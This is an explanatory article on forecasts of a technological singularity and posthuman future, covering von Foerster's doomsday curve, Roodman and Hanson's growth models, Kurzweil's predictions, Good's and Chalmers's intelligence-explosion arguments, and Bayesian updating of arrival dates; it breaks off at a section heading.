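# Forecasts of a technological singularity and a posthuman future, and how to revise them on evidence

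## What the forecasts claim and what revising one means

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that people living before it cannot predict what life after it will be like. This use of the word goes back to *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on early electronic computing and had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's summary, not a quotation from von Neumann, and it gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes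 as close as one likes to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood around the point.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the word "singularity" in a narrower sense. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) defined the transition as the arrival of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. He took the word from mathematics, where it means a point where some regularity breaks down, and from physics, where it means a point where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He added that nothing need become infinite. He listed the idea in Ulam's obituary separately, for comparison with his own.

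### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tried to sort out the resulting confusion in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He complained that people were using the word "singularity" for three theses with different premises. Each thesis has a modest core claim and a much bolder version.

Accelerating change is the thesis that advances in technology speed up later advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago. People tend to expect about as much change in the future as they have already lived through, which on this view is too little. The strong version holds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the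 best-known advocate.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, faster than the last. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, since intelligence has always been the source of technology, if technology can produce a mind smarter than any human, that mind can try to build an even smarter one. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a critical mass of uranium, and the process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches a physical limit.

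Vinge's thesis is that prediction has a limit, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon. Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong version rests on an analogy with chess. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you must play as well as it does. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict anything about a world that smarter minds run.

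The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but their strong versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other theses. One holds that prediction fails once such AI arrives, and the other that an intelligence explosion will then make progress faster than Moore's law predicts.

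So evidence against one thesis need not count against the others. Suppose chipmakers fall behind Moore's law and computing stops getting cheaper on schedule. That would weaken any arrival date based on hardware trends. It would do much less to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, which requires a machine that can design a better machine but doesn't require chips to improve at any particular rate. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) held roughly this combination of views. He called software the biggest bottleneck and hardware curves a poor guide to dates, but still took the argument for an explosion seriously.

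Suppose that machines smarter than people arrive but prove hard to improve, so that each improvement leads to an average of only 0.7 further improvements. Counting the first improvement, the total is then 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, or about 3.3, and the chain dies out. If the average were 1.01, the sum would have no limit. A firm finding of 0.7 would refute the strong version of the intelligence explosion. Technology could still accelerate at whatever pace people and machines managed together, and the world would still contain minds whose decisions people could not predict.

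The chess example is also evidence against the limit on prediction. An amateur playing Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict who will win. If people can foresee the broad results of superhuman systems in the same way, the future after those systems is not absolutely unpredictable, though an intelligence explosion may still produce them. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues that predictability comes in degrees, and that ruling out even one scenario counts as some predictability. For example, nobody may be able to predict where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but it is quite predictable that she will have arrived after five hours.

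Writers still disagree about which thesis the word "singularity" should name. Yudkowsky gives priority to Vinge's. Chalmers reserves the word for the intelligence explosion, but notes that it is also used loosely for rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He does not expect the strict kind, because the laws of physics as currently understood impose limits.

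### AGI, superintelligence and posthuman life

Many forecasts name a level of machine ability instead of using the word "singularity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ over which people it has to match. Chalmers, who calls this level "AI", requires a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Matching the best specialist in every field is a far harder test. Two forecasters using these different definitions could name dates ten years apart while agreeing about everything that will happen in between.

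Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests that "greatly" means at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He places AI+, a machine merely more intelligent than the most intelligent human, between human-level AI and superintelligence. His argument has three premises: human-level AI will come, it will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to superintelligence. Someone can accept the first two and still doubt the third.

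Authors have used "posthuman" in very different senses, and Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, thought the word often caused more confusion than clarity. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three general capacities far beyond the maximum that any present human can reach without new technology. The three are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people). A person with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for five hundred years would meet this definition, so the term does not refer specifically to machines.

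The claim that humans will become posthuman is separate from any claim about AI. Chalmers lists four places for humans in a world with machines smarter than they are: extinction, isolation from the machines, life alongside them as inferiors, and integration, where people enhance their brains or move their minds onto computers and become superintelligent themselves. Only integration would make humans posthuman, and it needs its own support. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 60%, and the chance of integration, if superintelligence comes, at 25%. The chance that humans become posthuman in this way is then 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. Humans could also become posthuman without superintelligence. Medicine that halted ageing would produce posthumans in Bostrom's sense, and Bostrom accordingly lists the transformation of human biology and the overtaking of human intelligence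 by machines as separate questions about the future.

### Conditions and dates

Many of these forecasts depend on a stated condition. Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of interest, or active prevention. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because "there will be a singularity unless something prevents it" is close to empty. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is also conditional, and it gives no date. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

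A conditional forecast of this kind isn't tested if its condition fails. If governments banned the training of large AI models next year and AGI then failed to appear, someone who had forecast AGI by 2040 "unless there is a deliberate slowdown" would not have been wrong. To get an unconditional probability from such a forecast, one also needs the probability of a slowdown and the probability of AGI if a slowdown happens. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2040 is 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown is as likely as not. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. A forecaster who quotes 70% and one who quotes 45% may therefore agree.

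A forecast also needs a usable statement of when the event will happen. Ulam recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely, almost at once. It did not come, and Ulam wrote that the fear was fortunately wrong. It is hard to say how wrong, because "extremely likely" could mean 80% or 99%, and "almost at once" could mean two years or ten.

An arrival distribution settles such questions in advance. It is a forecaster's probabilities for each possible date of an event, including the possibility that the event never happens. Here is an invented one for AGI, as someone might have stated it at the end of 2025:

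| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 14% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 7% | 50% |
| 2031–2050 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2050 | 10% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance of AGI reaches one half, is the end of 2030. This gap is normal for a distribution with a long tail of late dates. The forecaster considers 2027 the likeliest year but still gives a 78% chance that it will end without AGI. The average arrival date is not useful here because any chance that AGI never arrives makes it infinite. Even the median exists only if the forecaster gives AGI at least an even chance of ever arriving.

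Confusion between mode and median has dogged the best-known recent forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a dated story of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstanding: 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and their medians had been somewhat later. How much later is on record in AI Futures' *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the group behind the scenario. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. Several newspapers nevertheless set the old most likely year beside a newer median and reported the difference as a change of mind, which overstates the change. (The group's dates have in fact moved since, and by the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) they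 had become slightly earlier again.)

The same post distinguishes a model's output from a forecaster's belief. In April 2025, two variants of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone short of AGI. Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he allowed that the model might be flawed or leave out something important.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To revise a forecast is to change these probabilities when evidence comes in, and the rule for doing so is short. Let H be the hypothesis that the forecast is right and E the new evidence. Then

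$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds that a forecast is right after new evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the forecast is right, divided by its probability if the forecast is wrong.

Someone who gives a forecast a 20% chance of being right puts the odds at 1 to 4. If they then see evidence that is three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, the odds triple to 3 to 4. The new probability is 3/7, or about 43%, which is more than double the original but still below 50%.

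Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 situations like this one, the forecast is right in 20 and wrong in 80. The evidence appears in 12 of the 20 cases where the forecast is right (60%) and in 16 of the 80 where it is wrong (20%). So when the evidence appears, the forecast is right in 12 of 28 cases, again 43%. A forecaster who counts the evidence as support must also count its absence against the forecast. When the evidence does not appear, the forecast is right in 8 of the remaining 72 cases, so its probability has to drop from 20% to 11%.

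Because only the likelihood ratio matters, the rival hypothesis needs as much care as the forecast. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would predict that this year's AI systems write better essays than last year's, but so would someone who expects AI to become a useful, ordinary technology. If both thought this equally probable, the ratio is 1 and neither has reason to change their view, however impressive the essays are.

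The rule also applies to a whole arrival distribution. The forecaster multiplies the chance for each period by the probability of the evidence if AGI arrives in that period, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 as it is otherwise. In the table above, the chance of arrival by then rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of "never" falls from 10% to 5%. The median moves two years earlier, to the end of 2028, and the most likely year is still 2027.

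## Forecasts drawn from long-run curves of growth

Some forecasters date a singularity by fitting a curve to a long record of population, economic output or computing power and extending the curve into the future. In an early example published in *Science*, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. World population was about 8.3 billion when that date passed.

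Von Foerster and his two colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, started from a standard model in biology. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food and space, and then their numbers level off. The three thought people might be different because they communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition plays against nature as if it were a single player, so more people could mean better living conditions and faster growth.

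### How growth reaches infinity at a finite date

Write N for the size of the population and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1+\beta}$$

where a is a constant. If β is 0, growth is exponential: the population doubles over a fixed interval and stays finite on every date. If β is above 0, the growth rate rises with the population. Dividing both sides by N to the power 1 + β and integrating gives

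$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^{1/\beta}}$$

where K and t₀ are constants. As t approaches t₀, the denominator goes to zero and N goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth.

Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Each doubling takes 2^(−β) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each takes half as long, so if the first takes 40 years, the next ones take 20, 10, 5 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. With β = 0.5 and the same first doubling, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and the total is about 137 years. The total is finite for any β above 0.

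If the population is now growing at a rate g per year, the curve reaches infinity in 1/(βg) years. With β = 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted them best:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The exponent of 0.99 puts β very close to 1. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, and the estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the curve put a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

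### The equation against the count

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The population was slightly ahead of the formula for about thirty years after publication. It began to fall behind in about 1993, halfway between publication and the predicted doomsday, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

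The formula's failure was visible earlier in growth rates. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). In the formula, growth passes 2.1% around 1980 and keeps rising. So from 1980 at the latest, the population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted, though its size stayed above the predicted level for another decade or so.

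The forecast is wrong even allowing for its stated margin of error. Moving the date of infinite population 5.5 years later, to 2032, and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives 14.8 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the actual number.

The forecast can be read as conditional on a trend that did not continue, but it also rested on a mistaken assumption about births. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) partly takes the conditional reading in *Doomsday Friday*, where he says the paper demonstrated that the old trend could not continue for another century, and it didn't. Von Foerster and colleagues also expected technology to keep people fed for at least three more generations, as it had for over 100, and they were broadly right. But they assumed that better conditions would go on producing more people, and thought that only a very difficult system of deliberate control, which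 they called a "peoplo-stat", could stop this. The system would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, and the rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. India and China used coercion, but Pielke gives the main credit to families who chose to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and city life spread.

It is hard to say how seriously the authors meant any of this. Von Foerster had trained as a magician. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has gone through von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the authors originally had humanity "choke" to death on the predicted day, then settled on the funnier "be squeezed". Von Foerster also wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* planned to print, and learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke.

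### From population to output

If population curves fail as forecasts because birth rates fall, economic output might be a better curve to extrapolate, since richer families have fewer children but still produce more. Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In his data, gross world product rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, measured in 1990 dollars.

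Roodman wanted to know whether allowing for chance would remove the infinity. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, as in von Foerster's, but random shocks also raise or lower output, with lasting effects. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly. He ran the model many times from 10,000 BCE to produce alternative histories. In one of the twenty he plotted, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE.

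Starting from 2019 output, the model still predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. An updated version in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still has a median of 2047.

These numbers are less secure than they look because they assume the model has the right form. Roodman checked this by fitting the model to the data up to a given date and using it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while the figures since 1990 have all been low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, the results should be scattered evenly, without runs of highs and lows. So the nineteenth century looks like a real break with the past,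 and recent growth looks slower and steadier than the hyperbolic model predicts.

The formula for the time left shows how much this matters. Roodman puts β for world output at about 0.55. His model predicts the growth rate from the size of the economy, and its median prediction for 2020 was about 7%. At that rate, output would reach infinity in 26 years, in 2046. But the world economy had recently been growing at about 3.5% a year, which gives 52 years, and the 2% typical of the richest countries gives 91. (These calculations leave out the random shocks.) If growth stays at 3.5%, repeating the calculation each year will always give 52 years.

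Roodman does not believe in infinite output either. New inventions take time to spread, and such delays are enough to keep output finite. In another of his simulations, the growing economy uses up its natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the long-run path of the world economy is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

### One curve or several jumps

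In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used similar data but treated the past two million years as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. His best-fitting hyperbola missed the data by 10% on average and went to infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponentials missed by 1.7%, though it had more adjustable constants. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period of growth.

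| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson suggested that a faster mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, or a certain level of technology. If another speed-up occurs and resembles the earlier ones, dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three previous speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". However, it rests on only three speed-ups, one of which comes from comparing animal brains with human economies. The timing is even less certain. If industry had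 lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

A simpler version of his model, which adds up four exponentials, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3. That is closer to the 19 years world output took to double between 2000 and 2019, by Roodman's figures. There is no sign yet of the doubling time approaching 6.3 years.

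Steady growth at today's rate is evidence against a hyperbolic curve, on which growth should be speeding up by now. It is much weaker evidence against Hanson's growth modes. In his model, growth stays constant until a new mode, growing fast inside the old economy, is large enough to noticeably raise the overall rate. In a farming economy that doubled every 909 years, there would have been little sign of industry coming. Hanson's view is also harder to refute because a new mode gives so little early evidence.

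Hanson's modes do not obviously avoid a singularity, either. Roodman pointed this out in an online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a critical review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the last, a mode that doubles every two weeks lasts 16 weeks. The next lasts less than a day, and all the modes after that last a few minutes together. The total time is finite, as it is for a hyperbola.

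Garfinkel's more basic doubt is about the data. Much of the ancient record is guesswork, some of it based on historians' own ideas about how populations grow. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many of these studies use, conceded jokingly that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Output figures do not provide an independent check, because economists calculate ancient output by multiplying the estimated population by a subsistence income.

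An error in one population estimate can make slowing growth look like accelerating growth. The usual estimates of world population are close to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, so growth sped up. If the figure for AD 1 is too low by a factor of 1.5, the real number was 255 million. The doubling times then become 1,670 years before AD 1 and 2,030 years after it, so growth slowed down. Errors of that size are quite possible.

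Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon evidence, which suggests that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. He thinks the likeliest alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in each era was mostly irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. Roodman agreed that the data are very bad and that growth may have come in episodes. But he objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether β equals 1, when any β above 0 makes the curve reach infinity in finite time.

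I think it's fair to say that nobody disputes the broad acceleration.

Output took many centuries to double in the ancient world and 19 years at the start of this century. We cannot tell from the ancient figures whether growth sped up along one smooth curve, and the curve can be used to date a singularity only if it did.

### The broken loop, and whether AI could mend it

There is better evidence for the mechanism than for the curve. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people have more ideas, and that in poor societies better technology feeds more people. He tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If he was right, technology should have advanced faster in the regions that started with more people, and it did. By 1500, the Old World was technologically ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia,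 and Australia was ahead of Tasmania.

A simplified equation shows what this loop does and how it can break. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of people working on new ideas, and suppose that

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{cR}{A^{\theta}}$$

where c is a constant and θ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In a society near subsistence, R rises in proportion to A, because better farming supports more people. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−θ). If θ is below 1, technology grows hyperbolically.

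Once richer families have fewer children, the number of researchers (R) no longer rises with the level of technology (A). If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n for other reasons, technology's growth rate settles at n/θ. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows. This fits the past century well, as the richest economies have grown at a fairly constant rate while the number of researchers has multiplied.

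In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) describes how population growth and technology drove each other until the 1960s, when technology stopped driving population growth. Industry could turn money into machines, but it could not turn money into researchers quickly enough to make up the difference. AI might make this possible. If a company can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, output funds research that raises output further, and R follows A again.

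According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, population growth cannot double world output much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that limit may not apply where machines can do the work of people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. He attributed the long acceleration in growth to a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so more output, and he attributed the recent steadiness to the breaking of that loop. He called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

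AI that can do research would not be enough by itself to make growth accelerate. In the equation above, θ must also be below 1, so the finding by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that research productivity is falling bears directly on the argument. Using the old curve for dates is also a problem, because Roodman's 2047 comes from a model in which the loop has never stopped working. If the loop broke in the twentieth century and only AI can restore it, you need to know when AI will arrive before you can use the curve, and you can't work that out from population and output since 10,000 BCE.

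### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast dates on progress in computing. His law of accelerating returns, set out in a 2001 essay and at book length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), holds that change accelerates because each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, uses the products of the last to create the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones.

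Kurzweil's main evidence is the price-performance of computing, meaning the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. He traced it back to around 1900 through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as the technology reached its limits. As one kind approached its limits, pressure grew to find another, whose own S-curve continued the overall trend. On his figures, the trend also steepened, with price-performance doubling every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end.

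Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029. He meant a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person through conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that this would happen by the end of 2029. He forecast the singularity for 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil reached the later date by comparing the capacity of computers with that of human brains. He estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity by the mid-2040s. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add 10^35 calculations per second each year, a billion times the capacity of all those brains. He judged this change profound enough to call the Singularity.

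So nothing becomes infinite in 2045. An exponential curve passes a level that Kurzweil chose, and another choice would give another date. The choice matters less than you might expect. If his estimate for the brain is too low by a factor of 1,000, that is ten doublings, and at one doubling a year the date moves by only ten years. A much more serious worry is that enough computing power may not be enough for intelligence. Kurzweil's answer was that brain scanning and research on algorithms were advancing exponentially too, and would supply the software in time. (He expected the same trends in biotechnology to extend human lifespans.)

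### How his dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil is unusual in having made many predictions for specific years and then graded them himself. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009 and 2019 in some detail. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The top two grades together account for 86% of the predictions.

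Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The ratings, which he published in 2013, were split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought that was rather good for predictions made ten years ahead.

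He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who gave 3,078 ratings in total. Because they were working in early 2020, he told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic. This time more than half the ratings were "false", the lowest grade.

The gap between 86% and about half for the same year arises partly from who did the grading. Kurzweil had a reputation at stake, and many of his statements leave room for judgement. For instance, he wrote that people would create most text in 2009 by speaking to a computer. If the software exists but few people use it, graders could disagree about whether that is partly right. The volunteers' count also differed because Armstrong had split the text into more statements.

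Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would rarely use paper books and keyboards would be rare. Both predictions were wrong because people liked books and keyboards, not because computers lacked power. Other predictions may have been early. He expected people to have relationships with artificial companions by 2019, which describes 2026 much better than it described 2019. His record therefore gives little reason to reject his hardware trend, but good reason to doubt his dates for how people will use the hardware. His forecast for 2029 depends on both hardware and software, and his forecast for 2045 depends on much more.

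### Whether the curve bends

The physicist Theodore Modis has a more basic objection. He had compiled lists of major turning points in the history of life and technology, and Kurzweil used them in *The Singularity Is Near* to show that such events were coming faster and faster. Modis thinks that Kurzweil drew the wrong curve through them. In nature, he argues, growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of a logistic curve, an S-curve with the equation

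$$x(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_m)}}$$

where M is the ceiling, b is the initial growth rate and t_m is the midpoint. At any moment the growth rate is b(1 − x/M). When x is 1% of its ceiling, growth is at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% it is still at 90%. With noisy data, nobody could tell this from an exponential curve. By the midpoint the growth rate has halved and the difference is obvious.

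Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over every time, while Modis expects the sequence itself to level off. The succession of five kinds of computing hardware is evidence for Kurzweil's view, but it covers only one trend over about a century and cannot show that there will be a tenth kind.

Modis's own curve has problems too. In *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his turning points and preferred the logistic. The logistic curve implied that change had already reached its fastest rate and would slow down. It also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, a conclusion no better founded than the lone Adam of 200 billion years ago. Both men also depend on lists of turning points, which people are likely to fill with recent events because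 they know more about them.

The growth rate is therefore the most useful thing to watch, since logistic growth slows well before it stops. The growth rate of world population, for example, began to fall after 1968, about 25 years before the population itself dropped below von Foerster's curve.

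## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The case for an intelligence explosion starts from the claim that once machines can do the work of the people who design them, every improvement in the machines is also an improvement in the designers. The argument does not depend on a long-run growth curve.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,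 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

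He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, to learn through reinforcement as a child does, and to be fluent in ordinary language. That describes today's AI systems rather well. He was wrong about the date, since he thought someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century.

The weak point in the argument is the word "unquestionably". Good's definition guarantees that the machine can design better machines than people can, but it leaves open how much better they will be and whether the next step will be as easy.

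### Vinge's four routes and his dates

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence. People might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

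Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

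Vinge expected progress to be much faster afterwards, and he drew an analogy with evolution to explain why. Natural selection tests a change through the survival or death of animals. People can imagine the consequences instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds to bring another speedup of the same kind.

Speed alone might not be enough, though. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running much faster, from strong superhumanity, which would be better in kind. A dog's mind sped up enough to live through a thousand years of a dog's experience might still never reach a human insight.

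### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set out the argument in a form that shows exactly what a critic has to deny. In his terms, AI is human-level, AI+ surpasses every human, and AI++ is superintelligence:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers also attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each line of his argument. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

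He gave two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because only some methods are easy to extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would have the same limitation. Machine learning is different, because researchers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

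The argument depends most on its third premise, which Chalmers supported by induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, so it can create a system more intelligent than itself, and so on for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Each step relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against the assumption of sustained growth.

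Chalmers described how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The generations would never end, but no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the system that began the series.

Chalmers thought such steeply diminishing returns unlikely because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person invented nothing important. That comparison is weak support, since Turing also had an excellent education and worked at the right time. Chalmers had a better reply to the separate worry that intelligence has an upper limit, arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it.

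The argument also doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. Chalmers showed that one self-amplifying capacity is enough, meaning a capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Other abilities may not improve along with it, and machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at, for example, making peace.

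### When improvements get harder to find

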